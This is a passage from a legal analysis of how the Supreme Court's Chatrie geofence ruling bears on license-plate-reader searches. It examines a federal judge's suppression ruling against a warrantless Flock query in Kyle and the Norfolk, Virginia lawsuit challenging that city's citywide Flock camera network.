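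The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects," and Gorsuch took "effects" to mean personal property. Google's agreement with Chatrie called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as you still own your car after handing the keys to a valet. He therefore concluded that police searched Chatrie's property when they made Google look through the data and then examined the results.

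This reasoning would probably not help drivers much. They have no agreement with Flock and cannot edit or delete its records of their cars, so it is hard to see what property of theirs police would search by querying a plate.

Alito's dissent first objected to hearing the case at all. Police had acted under a warrant, so the good-faith exception would almost certainly let prosecutors use the evidence whatever the Court said about searches. Google had also moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. Alito called the decision an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure. Kagan replied that the appeals court was free to reconsider good faith in light of the ruling.

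On the merits, Alito argued that Chatrie's position was weaker than Carpenter's because police had obtained two hours of location data instead of 127 days, had searched the area around a bank rather than following one man everywhere, and had relied on a feature that Chatrie chose to turn on. Kagan objected to the 127-day figure because the Court in *Carpenter* had said that seven days of data were enough to make it a search. Alito was right, though, that *Carpenter* had treated the length of the record as important, and *Chatrie* made it matter much less.

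Alito also rejected the property argument. He said that Chatrie might own a diary but not the fact that he had been at the credit union, and that if Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, police could have asked the proofreader about it. Alito warned that the warrant requirement might soon extend to all digital surveillance, and asked whether it would cover Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments.

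No other justice joined that warning. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the procedural part of the dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined only the parts on the third-party doctrine and *Carpenter*, and wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* or with hearing the case.

### What went back to the appeals court

The Supreme Court decided that police had conducted a search, but the search could still be lawful because they had a warrant. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether that warrant was valid at each of the three steps. A valid warrant needs probable cause and a specific description of what police may search. Chatrie argued that there was no probable cause to collect data on everyone near the credit union, and that police had chosen for themselves whom to investigate further.

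Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled for him at least on the second and third steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list. She noted that they had first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the number only because Google insisted.

The Fourth Circuit must also reconsider the good-faith exception. *NC Criminal Law* expects the exception to apply. If it does, Chatrie, like Carpenter, will remain convicted despite winning an important ruling. The ruling will still matter to other people because many other apps collect location data, including the Starbucks app, which *NC Criminal Law* gives as an example.

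### Public roads and stored records

*Knotts* is still good law. Kagan distinguished it without overruling it, partly by repeating that a car on a public road is in plain view. Police can still watch a car go by, or follow it into another state, without any reason. But since *Carpenter*, a long enough record of where a person has been can be private even if every stop was public.

The two positions are consistent if people's privacy in public depended on the expense of tracking them rather than on secrecy. Any neighbor could see them drive past, but having them followed for a month was prohibitively expensive until stored records removed that expense.

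Plate records have features of both sides of this divide. Flock returned just over 50 sightings of Kyle's rental car for a month. The carriers logged Carpenter's phone about 100 times a day, and Google logged Chatrie's about 50 times in two hours. Each plate sighting also comes from a camera that records the outside of a car, usually on a public road. In these respects a plate query looks more like the beeper. But an officer can search the stored records backward in time, for any driver and at almost no cost, and this ability is what most troubled Roberts and Kagan about phone records.

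Kagan's refusal to set a minimum period for phone data makes the problem harder. If the amount of data doesn't matter for cars either, a query that returns one photograph of a car on a highway is as much a search as one that returns 50, even though under *Knotts* the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in being on that highway. If the amount does matter for cars, judges will have to draw the kind of line Kagan declined to draw, and decide how many sightings over how many days are too many.

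## Why the judge held that the Flock query was a search

Hill does not appear to have set a minimum number of days or sightings. According to *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026), she ruled on Alaniz's warrantless collection of about a month of a car's location history. Her holding covers both databases he used, Flock and Vehicle Manager, although nearly all the news coverage is about Flock.

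The judge argued that people reasonably expect to be free from persistent tracking, even on public roads. Plate readers record every car that passes, including those of people nobody suspects, and police can look back through the records whenever they want. In her view, a month of these records reveals enough about a driver's life to intrude on that expectation. She therefore concluded that the query was a search, and that it was unconstitutional because Alaniz had neither a warrant nor probable cause.

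### Privacy on a public road

States require drivers to display license plates so that other people can read them. Courts have generally found that "mere observation" of something in plain view is not a search, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) concluded that police ordinarily do not conduct a search when a plate reader first reads a plate. Prosecutors in *Kyle* argued more broadly, relying on *Knotts*, that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in any of their movements on public roads.

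Hill replied that cell phones, too, "move in public places where people can see you in plain view," as Smalley reported. The Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant for Timothy Carpenter's location records, even though anyone on the street could have seen him outside a RadioShack. Being visible in public therefore does not by itself defeat a claim of privacy.

That answers the simplest version of the objection but not a narrower one, which is that phones also go indoors, whereas a roadside camera sees only the outside of a car. The fact that phones go indoors mattered a great deal to both Roberts and Kagan. Flock Safety made this argument before Hill ruled, in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology*, which stressed that Google's Location History recorded movements inside homes and other private places, and that *Chatrie* does not mention plate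 readers.

The separate opinions in *Jones* help Hill more on this point than the phone cases. The GPS tracker in *Jones* followed a Jeep, which stayed outdoors, but five justices still thought four weeks of tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Alaniz also collected about four weeks of a car's movements, though in much less detail.

It is also unclear what makes an expectation reasonable. Hill appealed to ordinary experience with her example of an acquaintance who produces a 30-day log of someone's driving, which most people would find alarming. But plate readers are now so common and so often in the news that many drivers may expect police to have such a log. If the test depended only on what people actually expect, police could reduce everyone's rights by installing more cameras and publicizing them.

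The Supreme Court addressed this problem in a footnote to *Smith v. Maryland*, where it imagined the government announcing on national television that police would now enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said they would keep their rights, and judges would have to ask what people are entitled to expect. Hill seems to have reasoned the same way. According to *Reason*, she called freedom from "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance while in public" a reasonable expectation, which is a judgment about what police should be able to do as much as a description of what drivers believe.

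### A record of every car

Hill wrote that the Flock system is "not targeted on a single individual" and gathers information about "all vehicles that pass by any network-connected camera at all times." This was her main reason for not applying *Knotts*, in which officers used what she called a "rudimentary beeper" to follow one drum of chloroform bought by a man they already suspected. Rehnquist had left open whether different principles would apply to "dragnet-type law enforcement practices," and Hill described Flock searches as "approaching" such a practice. She could therefore rule for Kyle without rejecting *Knotts*.

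The size of the database matters to Kyle's case, even though Alaniz typed in only one plate and the photographs of millions of other cars added nothing to what he learned about hers. Nobody suspected the driver of the Mazda when cameras in several states photographed it, so there was a trail for him to find only because the system records everybody. Roberts made much the same point about phone companies in *Carpenter*.

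A harder objection is that Flock's police customers own their records. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, investigators obtained records from private companies, and the Court treated obtaining them as the search. If a department may photograph a plate without a warrant and keep the picture, it is not obvious why its officers need a warrant to look at the picture again.

Hill held that the search occurred when Alaniz ran the query. That makes sense only if a month of sightings is more private when combined than any one of them is alone. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Carpenter*, but that case involved data the police did not yet have. Alaniz's query fell between obtaining new data and rereading the Tulsa County sheriff's own files, because a trip across several states must have passed cameras belonging to many agencies.

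### Looking back in time

Hill also rejected the implication, in the government's reliance on *Knotts*, that Flock merely saves police time, like Rehnquist's searchlight. According to MacLean and Zwillinger, she thought that plate databases do more than speed up individual observations, because officers can use them to reconstruct past travel. She wrote that the database "serves up the information to law enforcement on demand."

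When Alaniz first saw the Mazda, most of its trip to California was already over. He could not have learned where it had been the week before by following it from then on, even with other officers' help, or by tracking it with a beeper.

Detectives also reconstruct past journeys by asking motel clerks, collecting fuel receipts and watching security footage, usually without a warrant if people cooperate. But they need to know which motels to visit, and they seldom go to that much trouble without a reason. Alaniz had no reason beyond the California plate, and his query took only seconds. Hill objected to this ease. She wrote that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog" where people have been for weeks and consult the results "for any purpose whenever convenient."

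In its article on *Chatrie*, Flock Safety argues that other safeguards can restrict what officers do with the data, including retention limits, audit logs, access controls and local oversight. These have some value, especially against officers who look up a former partner. They did little to protect Kyle, because Alaniz had authorized access and the system accepted the reasons he typed. A supervisor might have questioned those reasons later, but a judge would have denied him a warrant before he learned anything.

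### Fifty sightings in a month

The government's best argument is that there are gaps between the cameras. Flock Safety describes its records as "discrete, point-in-time observations" rather than an "always-on dossier." A federal judge in Norfolk, Virginia, accepted a similar argument in January 2026, finding that the city's 176 Flock cameras were not extensive enough to be unconstitutional, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*.

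A month of phone records would contain about 3,000 locations at the rate in *Carpenter* and more than 21,000 at the rate in *Chatrie*, compared with about 50 for Kyle.

Hill held that the query was a search even though she conceded that plate records are less precise and less comprehensive than phone records. She was clearly right that they are less comprehensive, but she may have conceded too much about precision. A cell-site record placed Carpenter somewhere within an area of up to four square miles, whereas a Flock record includes a photograph and places a car in front of a particular camera at a particular time.

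The gaps between sightings hid less of Kyle's trip than the number suggests, because a car on an interstate has few places to turn off, and two sightings an hour apart usually establish the road between them. Fifty sightings were enough to show where the Mazda had started, how far west it had gone and that it had turned back soon after arriving. Alaniz thought this pointed to drug trafficking and used it to justify holding Kyle for the dog. Prosecutors therefore needed the trip to be revealing enough to justify the wait, even though their defense of the query depended on the records of that trip revealing very little. These claims are hard to make together, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because a fact can be both suspicious and public.

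Hill's concern about long records goes back to *Jones* and *Carpenter*, where justices worried that location data would show visits to doctors, lawyers, clinics and political meetings. Published accounts of her opinion do not quote her on such visits, and the only travel they report from Kyle's records is one long road trip. A single record from a camera outside a clinic shows only that a car went past. Repeated records could suggest more, for example if a car passes the same clinic every Tuesday morning and again an hour later.

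How much a month of records reveals depends on where someone lives and drives. A camera at the only entrance to a subdivision logs every time a resident leaves and comes home. Someone who drives mostly on rural roads might not appear in the database.

Kagan's point in *Chatrie* that officers can't know in advance what location data will show offers a way around this difficulty. By the same logic, Alaniz's query was a search whether it returned 50 highway sightings or weekly visits to a psychiatrist. But it would also have been a search if it had returned two sightings, or none. Hill did not go that far, and she repeatedly stressed the length of the record, which was central to *Carpenter* but which Kagan had treated as nearly irrelevant.

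The right that the Supreme Court recognized in *Carpenter* concerned the whole of a person's physical movements, and fifty sightings in a month fall far short of that. Hill instead described the right as freedom from persistent, dragnet-style surveillance, so the way the system collects its data matters more than how complete any one driver's trail is. An appeals court could well insist on the wording in *Carpenter*, and this is probably where her reasoning is most vulnerable.

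Prosecutors might also object that the car was a rental. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that defendants can assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights, so Kyle could not challenge a search of an earlier customer's movements. The objection would fail for the days when she had the car, which presumably include the trip to California. News coverage does not mention whether prosecutors raised it.

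### No warrant and no probable cause

Once Hill had decided that the query was a search, he quickly concluded that it was unconstitutional. Alaniz had no warrant and no grounds for one, since a California plate is not evidence of a crime.

Alaniz's query would have failed under a more lenient rule too. A court could hold, for example, that police need only reasonable suspicion to look up a plate, since the records reveal less than phone data, but Alaniz did not have even that. *Kyle* was therefore an easy case for anyone who thinks there should be some limit on plate searches, and it offers little guidance on how strict the limit should be. A detective who looked up the plate of a car seen leaving a burglary would have a much stronger position.

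### What "indiscriminate mass surveillance" described

Hill applied this phrase to the system. Alaniz's search was arbitrary, but it targeted a single car and was not mass surveillance. According to Slashdot's *US Judge Rules Flock Search Was Mass Surveillance* (2026), the phrase covers any system that keeps "continuously updated" location histories of all the vehicles its cameras film, so it would also cover Flock's competitors if their systems work the same way.

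Hill used the phrase to explain why searching the database intruded on Kyle's privacy. She did not hold that police violate the Fourth Amendment when they photograph passing cars or store the pictures. She also could not easily have ordered anyone to take cameras down, because Kyle had asked only to exclude evidence from her own trial, and Flock was not a party to the case.

Police in Oklahoma can therefore keep their cameras and hot-list alerts. They can also still query the database without a warrant, since the ruling binds no other court, but the evidence might now be suppressed if the case comes before Hill or a judge who agrees with her. With a warrant, they could run the same month-long search that she found unlawful without one in *Kyle*.

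MacLean and Zwillinger, whose article is partly advice for plate-reader companies, think a court could rule differently on a more limited search. In their reading, Hill was influenced by the 30 days of history, the more than 50 sightings and the coverage of several states. A search of one town's cameras for one afternoon would have none of these. They advise companies to document how densely their cameras are placed, how long they keep data and how much of a car's movements a search can reconstruct, since courts may decide future cases on such details.

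The case also did not require Hill to rule on a search by vehicle description or a request for every car that passed a certain corner. These searches start from a vehicle type or a place and may expose hundreds of drivers for a few minutes each. Her reasoning about long records would not easily apply to them. Kagan's reasoning in *Chatrie* might, because the geofence request in that case also began with a place and a time.

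### The evidence Hill suppressed

Hill excluded all the Flock evidence and everything officers found in the car, according to Bot Mutiny. Constantin described the order slightly more broadly, as covering all evidence gathered after the search began. Because Alaniz ran the plate before he pulled Kyle over, that description would also cover her answers to his roadside questions. Under either description, prosecutors cannot show the jury the methamphetamine.

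An unlawful database query can lead a court to exclude drugs that officers later found in a car. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), courts ask whether police obtained the later evidence by exploiting the earlier violation. Alaniz relied on the travel records when he questioned Kyle, asked to search the car and held her for the dog, so each step toward the drugs depended at least partly on the query.

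Prosecutors could dispute the connection between the Flock query and the evidence. Alaniz was already following the Mazda when he ran the plate, and Hill found that Alaniz had a lawful reason to stop it. Alaniz might have questioned Kyle and called for a dog without opening Flock, and she might have told him about California herself. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the Supreme Court admitted drugs found after an unlawful stop because the officer had meanwhile discovered an outstanding arrest warrant, which broke the link between the violation and the evidence. No comparable discovery is known in Kyle's case.

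### The good-faith exception

None of the published accounts of the ruling explains how prosecutors or Hill dealt with the good-faith exception. Hill suppressed the evidence, so either she rejected the exception or prosecutors did not ask her to apply it. The difference could matter on appeal because appeals courts usually refuse to consider arguments that a party did not make in the trial court.

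The prosecutors' position had some support. Alaniz ran his query in May 2026, before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on June 29. At the time, nearly every court that had considered plate searches had allowed them, including federal courts in Oklahoma. It would be a little harsh to expect a deputy to foresee a conclusion that so many judges had rejected.

Trial judges' rulings are not the binding precedent that *Davis* requires, however, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on *Knotts*. A similar argument worked for GPS tracking that officers had carried out before *Jones*. In *United States v. Aguiar* (2013), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals held that officers had reasonably relied on *Knotts* when they attached a tracker to a suspect's car without a warrant.

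That argument is weaker for Alaniz than for the officers in *Aguiar*, who acted in 2009, before *Jones* and *Carpenter*. By 2026, police had known for eight years that a long record of someone's location can be private even if the person was mostly in public.

Even if the exception applied to the query, it would not excuse the delay, so prosecutors might be able to use the travel records as evidence but not the methamphetamine.

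### How an appeals court could avoid the Flock question

Because Hill gave two reasons for excluding the drugs, the Tenth Circuit could uphold the order without deciding whether the query was a search. It could assume that Alaniz was free to look up the plate, then decide whether the California plate, the short trip and Kyle's answers together gave him reasonable suspicion. If they did not, he should have let her go, and the drugs are inadmissible for that reason alone. This would not go far beyond *Robbins*, where the Tenth Circuit took much the same view of a long road trip.

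Judges often prefer to decide only what a case requires, particularly when the larger question is new and other courts are still considering it. The Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits have plate-reader cases before them, and the Tenth Circuit could reasonably wait for their rulings.

The judges could not avoid the Flock question so easily if they disagreed with Hill about the length of the stop. They might think that a very short trip to California in a rental car was suspicious enough to justify waiting for a dog. But Alaniz knew of the trip from Flock, and an officer generally can't use the results of an unlawful search to justify a detention. The judges would then have to decide whether the query was lawful, unless they relied on the good-faith exception or concluded that Kyle's answers were enough by themselves.

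The travel records pose a smaller problem. Alaniz obtained at least some of them before the stop, so the length of the stop cannot justify excluding them. If prosecutors appealed the exclusion of both the records and the drugs, the court would need another reason to exclude the records. But the records are of little use to the prosecution without the drugs, and the court might say that the issue no longer matters.

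A decision based only on the stop would give Kyle the win but change very little for drivers elsewhere, because police in the Tenth Circuit's six states would still have no binding rule on plate searches.

### Flock's response and other reactions

A Flock spokesperson told Smalley that Hill had gone against "the overwhelming weight of authority" on plate readers, including several recent decisions in Oklahoma. The company expects a higher court to overturn the ruling. Its description of the case law is accurate, as Hill herself had acknowledged. Constantin counted three other federal courts in Oklahoma that had ruled the other way.

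The number of contrary rulings matters less than it seems to, because many predate *Chatrie* and none binds the Tenth Circuit. But timing does not explain all of the disagreement. More than two months after the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, Judge Phillips in California still concluded that a Flock query is not a search.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University who wrote *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*, called the ruling "a direct result of Chatrie." He told Smalley that it was the first time a court had said that police need a warrant for some plate-reader searches. In his view, Hill chose to see Flock as a tracking system that can capture all of someone's movements rather than as "a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters." Hill had that choice because both descriptions are true and the Supreme Court has not told judges which one should count.

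Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice was more confident. He argued that the factors the justices used in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T" and expected *Kyle* to be "the first of many" such decisions. His organization is suing Norfolk over its Flock cameras and would benefit if other judges followed Hill. But his prediction has some support, because judges had already begun to apply *Chatrie* beyond Google's data. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling that warrants for tower dumps were unconstitutional. When the Supreme Court issued *Chatrie*, some scholars also expected it to affect plate readers, according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*.

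Commentators disagree about how much *Kyle* changes. Reason emphasized that lawsuits against plate readers had been "almost uniformly unsuccessful" and that Hill's ruling was an exception. A month later, Tokson argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. That is too broad a description of *Kyle*, because Hill ruled against a search of the records and not against the cameras themselves.

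Smalley also reported that experts think Flock would be much less valuable to police if they needed warrants for long location histories. The loss would be greatest for searches like Alaniz's, in which an officer looks up a passing car hoping to find something suspicious. Detectives investigating a known crime often have enough evidence for a warrant, though not always at the start, when they most want the records.

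### Whether prosecutors will appeal

On October 7, 2026, Smalley reported that authorities in Oklahoma had not said whether they would appeal. As of early December, no news outlet appeared to have reported an appeal or said whether the charge against Kyle was still pending.

Whether to appeal is up to the federal government, which brought the case, and the Solicitor General has to approve any appeal. Federal law gives the government 30 days to appeal an order suppressing evidence. For an order entered on October 1, the 30th day was a Saturday, so the deadline moved to Monday, November 2. Prosecutors can get more time by asking the judge for an extension, or by asking her to reconsider the ruling, which restarts the 30-day period. An appeal may also have gone unreported, since a notice of appeal is a short filing that reporters can easily miss.

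Prosecutors have good reasons to appeal. They can't use the 91 pounds of methamphetamine as evidence, and they can hardly convict Kyle of intending to distribute it without that evidence. But an appeal is risky because Hill's ruling binds no other judge, while a published Tenth Circuit decision in Kyle's favor would restrict plate searches in six states. The government might prefer to defend these searches in a case where the officer had a better reason for looking up the car and the length of the stop was not also in dispute.

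## Norfolk, Virginia: a challenge to a whole camera network

Melisa Kyle challenged a single search of one car's records, while the two drivers who brought *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* tried to stop Norfolk, Virginia, from running its Flock cameras without warrants. Police had no reason to suspect either driver of wrongdoing. Lee Schmidt is a Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk, and Crystal Arrington is a healthcare worker from neighboring Portsmouth who often drives clients to appointments in Norfolk. They sued the city and its police chief, Mark Talbot, in October 2024, according to *Judge Rules Lawsuit Challenging Norfolk's Use of Flock Cameras Can Proceed* (2025), published by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represent them.

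A defendant who asks a court to suppress evidence already knows that police searched for something and found it. The judge examines that search, and if the defendant wins, the jury doesn't see the evidence but the cameras keep running. Schmidt and Arrington had no evidence to suppress. They sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights, and asked for an order against the whole network. Norfolk could not rely on the good-faith exception, because it only concerns evidence at trial. But the drivers had to show that the cameras had harmed them, even though no officer had ever looked up their plates. They also had no careless deputy to point to, so they had to argue from what the whole system could do.

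Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead in February 2025, finding it plausible that the cameras tracked the whole of the drivers' movements. On January 27, 2026, after both sides had gathered evidence, he ruled for Norfolk without a trial.

### 176 cameras in 75 places

Norfolk's police decided in 2022 to rent 20 Flock cameras. By early 2023 the plan had grown to 172, at $2,500 each per year (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026, *Opening Brief of Appellants*). The city later added four more, one of which is not active. Police favored areas with a lot of violent crime and tried to place the cameras where criminals could not easily avoid them.

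Some intersections have four cameras, one for each direction of travel. Davis's *Opinion and Order* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia therefore describes the 176 cameras as 75 clusters. The clusters are spread over 66 square miles and about 1,700 miles of road. Police can also use 43 Flock cameras in the city that belong to others, including some at Home Depot and Lowe's stores.

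The city's cameras logged 41 million passing vehicles in about four weeks in the spring of 2025. Norfolk kept each record for 30 days until a new Virginia law cut the period to 21 days on July 1, 2025. The limit does not cover records that officers have downloaded.

From February 19 to early July 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car at least 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Flock cameras across the region, including Norfolk's, recorded Arrington 849 times. The city's expert calculated that Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt an average of 3.2 times a day and Arrington 2.1 times. At those rates, a search of all 21 days would return about 67 sightings of his car and 44 of hers, similar to the roughly 50 that Alaniz got for Kyle's rental car. Most people in Norfolk would appear less often, because both cars were among the 5 percent that the cameras read most.

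### What the experts said the images could reveal

Chad Higdon-Topaz, a mathematician working for the drivers, simulated more than 15,000 car trips within Norfolk, based on data about how people there travel. About 79 percent of the trips passed at least one city camera. In 55 percent, someone could infer part of the route from the first and last sightings. For a driver who repeats six different trips, he calculated a 99.4 percent chance that police could reconstruct at least one of them and a 77.9 percent chance that they could reconstruct at least three. These averages may not fit many real drivers, because most people's trips start or end at home, and cameras are much denser in some neighborhoods than in others.

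The drivers' other expert, the crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, used their actual records. Flock cameras recorded Arrington 14 times on one day. One of them recorded her heading into her father's neighborhood, and about an hour later she was heading out. Wheeler inferred that she had visited her father, and for how long. He also identified Schmidt's regular trips to the supermarket. Wheeler conceded that he could not be certain. The inference about Arrington's visit also depends on knowing where her father lives, but police could usually find that out.

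Norfolk relied on Valentin Estevez, a labor economist, who called Wheeler's conclusions speculative. He calculated that on days with several sightings of a driver's car, the sightings were an average of 45 to 50 minutes and about three miles apart. He had first discarded about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete. Davis assumed that this made the count of sightings too low, but saw no evidence that many were missing.

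Soyfer and Frommer object that the average gap includes hours when the cars were parked. They imagine someone photographed twice on the way to work, 15 minutes apart, and twice on the way home. The gaps average three hours over the day, but only 15 minutes while the person is driving. The criticism is fair, because a parked car isn't making trips that the cameras miss. But the cameras usually don't show where the car is parked, which is often the most private fact about the trip.

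### Baltimore's surveillance planes

Davis had to follow a 2021 decision by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. That case, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, involved another system that recorded a whole city.

Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph the city from planes. The planes covered about 90 percent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, but not at night or in bad weather. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but the company's analysts could follow a dot from place to place. The company kept the images for 45 days. Baltimore had ended the flights by the time the full court heard the case, but police still had some of the images.

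A closely divided court held that looking at those images without a warrant would probably violate the Fourth Amendment. The blur gave people little protection because most start and end the day at home, and police could combine the images with addresses and other records to identify the person shown as a dot. The majority compared the program to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city, at least while they were outdoors in daylight. It distinguished the brief tracking that police could always do from "prolonged tracking that can reveal intimate details through habits and patterns."

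Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented, noting that an analyst needed hours of work to reconstruct a couple of hours of one person's movements. A Flock search takes seconds, so his objection would be much weaker in the Norfolk case.

Both sides in *Schmidt* can find support in the Baltimore decision. The plaintiffs can point out that the court found a search even though the planes couldn't track people overnight or indoors. Norfolk can respond that the planes recorded nearly every outdoor movement in Baltimore while they were flying. On almost any drive in Norfolk, a car is out of the cameras' view most of the time.

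### Who may challenge the photographs

People need standing to sue in federal court, which requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen. Norfolk argued that the drivers lacked standing because no officer had searched for their cars or was likely to.

Davis considered the collection of photographs separately from searches of the database, as a federal judge in Chicago had in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* (2025), another suit over plate readers. Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the taking and storing of photographs because the city was constantly photographing them and keeping the images. They could not challenge searches of the database because police had never run their plates, except in connection with the lawsuit, and the drivers did not expect them to.

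Kyle, by contrast, could contest Alaniz's query because he had searched for the car she was driving, and Hill never held that the cameras themselves were unlawful. Both rulings could therefore be right if a city may photograph cars without a warrant but needs one to pull up weeks of a driver's history.

If only collection counted, Norfolk would win easily, because photographs that nobody looks at reveal nothing about where anyone has been. But Davis did not rest his decision on that point. He also asked what a search of the database could show, and on that question he and Hill do seem to disagree.

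### Why the judge said "not today"

Davis reasoned that public surveillance becomes a search when it captures "the whole, or nearly the whole, of a person's movements." He thought Norfolk's network fell far short. The phone records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 locations a day, 30 to 50 times as many as the cameras recorded for each driver. Even at its best, he wrote, the network had "many thousands more blind spots than it has 'unblinking eyes.'" He compared its coverage to what would show if a black sheet of paper with 75 holes were laid over every picture from the Baltimore planes.

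The cameras also can't track people once they leave their cars. Davis did not treat this as decisive, because five justices in *Jones* had thought that tracking a car for a month was a search. But the GPS device in that case tracked the car continuously, while Norfolk's cameras usually missed where a trip began, where it ended and where the driver stopped on the way.

Davis accepted that a well-placed camera might link a driver to one church or business, but reasoned that police could learn as much from a lawful video camera outside the church. The judges in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case were worried about the combined picture of a person's movements. He quoted the appeals court in Antoine Jones's case, which had said that complete travel records reveal "not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts."

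The drivers argued that police could fill the gaps with other information, such as home addresses and video footage. Davis rejected this "jigsaw theory". He wrote that the more work police have to do to complete a route, the less the cameras can be said to have recorded it. In Baltimore, the extra work mostly identified people who appeared as dots in images that already showed where they had gone. This distinction is valid but limited, because Baltimore's police also needed other information to find the same person again the next morning, and the Fourth Circuit did not think that made the program constitutional.

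Davis also found some support in the new Virginia law, which shortened the retention period and limited the reasons for a search. He took it as a sign that the public accepted plate readers within those limits. The law is not strong evidence of that, and he acknowledged that judges can't simply defer to legislators about what the Constitution requires.

The ruling covers Norfolk's network as it stood. Davis wrote that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but "not today" in Norfolk. In a footnote, he imagined a city putting cameras on one street corner after another. A court might then have to treat the network like the GPS tracker in *Jones*. He thought it impossible to set a fixed number of sightings that would be too many.

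That city may soon be real. Flock's chief executive has described his vision as "a Flock camera on every street corner," according to Soyfer and Frommer. Norfolk officers have asked for more cameras, and one told colleagues that they were "in desperate need" of them. The deputy chief replied that the department would consider new locations when it had the money.

A search can also cover a larger area without any new cameras in Norfolk. Davis based his analysis on the city's own 75 clusters, and Norfolk now shares its records only with other agencies in Virginia. Alaniz's search, by contrast, returned sightings from several states. If the test is how completely a search reconstructs someone's travel, the analysis should include every camera whose records the officer can search, wherever it is.

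Flock Safety called the decision "a clear and definitive legal win" in *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026), but acknowledged that the outcome depended on the facts in Norfolk, including the number of cameras and the retention period. The article misquotes Davis's "75 camera clusters" as "175 camera track clusters," which makes the network he approved look more than twice as extensive as it was.

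### The argument that police need not see everything

The drivers appealed in February 2026. On the day of the ruling, the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader* (2026) contrasted the decision with Talbot's 2023 remark to the city council that it was hard to drive far in Norfolk without passing a camera.

In their appeal brief, Soyfer and Frommer argue that Davis used the wrong test. The Supreme Court recognized a right to privacy in the whole of a person's movements, but they say surveillance can violate that right without capturing all of those movements. They propose three questions drawn from *Carpenter*: whether the technology can reveal habits, whether it is much cheaper than older methods, and whether it lets police look into the past.

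Norfolk does badly on the second and third. The cameras cost about $437,500 a year, while the lawyers estimate that posting officers at the same spots around the clock would cost more than $32 million in salaries. The cameras also record everyone, so police can later look up people they had no interest in at the time.

The harder question is whether the cameras can reveal habits. The drivers' lawyers say a judge should consider what the technology can do, not what it happened to record. They rely partly on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which federal agents measured the heat coming from a house to find out whether someone was growing marijuana inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the agents had to infer what the heat meant. The drivers say a detective likewise conducts a search when inferring a visit from two sightings an hour apart.

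They also dispute Davis's comparison with phone records. *Carpenter*'s 101 locations a day average about four an hour. Norfolk residents drive for only about an hour a day, and on days when the cameras recorded Schmidt or Arrington, they usually did so at least three times. By this measure, the two kinds of surveillance record locations about equally often. The comparison is useful but ignores what a phone records when its owner stops moving. Repeated readings from one place can show that someone stayed there all night, while a camera down the street can show only that the car has not come back past it.

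The drivers' case therefore depends on repeated sightings that show a routine. A single sighting on the road to a clinic reveals very little, but one every Tuesday for three weeks might reveal a lot. Davis said almost nothing about such repetition. The Fourth Circuit discussed it at length in the Baltimore case, so it is probably the drivers' best argument for reversing his decision.

In the trial court, Norfolk replied that nothing it did amounted to tracking. It argued that its cameras photograph the outsides of cars on public roads, where drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy. In a brief quoted in the Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the city wrote that "[n]o single photograph could reveal the whole of Plaintiffs' physical movements." It said that only a search of the database could put the photographs together,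 and that nobody had run one. The city also argued that *Carpenter* and the Baltimore ruling apply only when police capture the whole of someone's movements. The federal government filed a statement supporting Norfolk.

The drivers answer that the city can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by collecting data first and searching it later. If it could, they say, the government could record every phone call in the country as long as it got a warrant before listening. The example is powerful, but phone calls are private before anyone records them, while the outside of a car is not. The drivers still need to persuade the court that the pictures are private as a collection, even though each one alone is not.

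The plaintiffs' second argument does not depend on privacy. They say that when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, "search" had its ordinary meaning of a deliberate investigation, and that photographing every car to solve crimes is one. Davis held that Supreme Court precedent ruled out this argument.

Several organizations filed briefs supporting the drivers in April 2026, from the ACLU (described on its *Schmidt v. Norfolk* page) to the libertarian Cato Institute. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Innocence Project* (Wasserman, 2026) cites a statistical study that found Norfolk's cameras are concentrated in majority-Black neighborhoods. People who live there may be much easier to track than Davis's averages and the network's 75 clusters suggest.

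### What *Chatrie* changes

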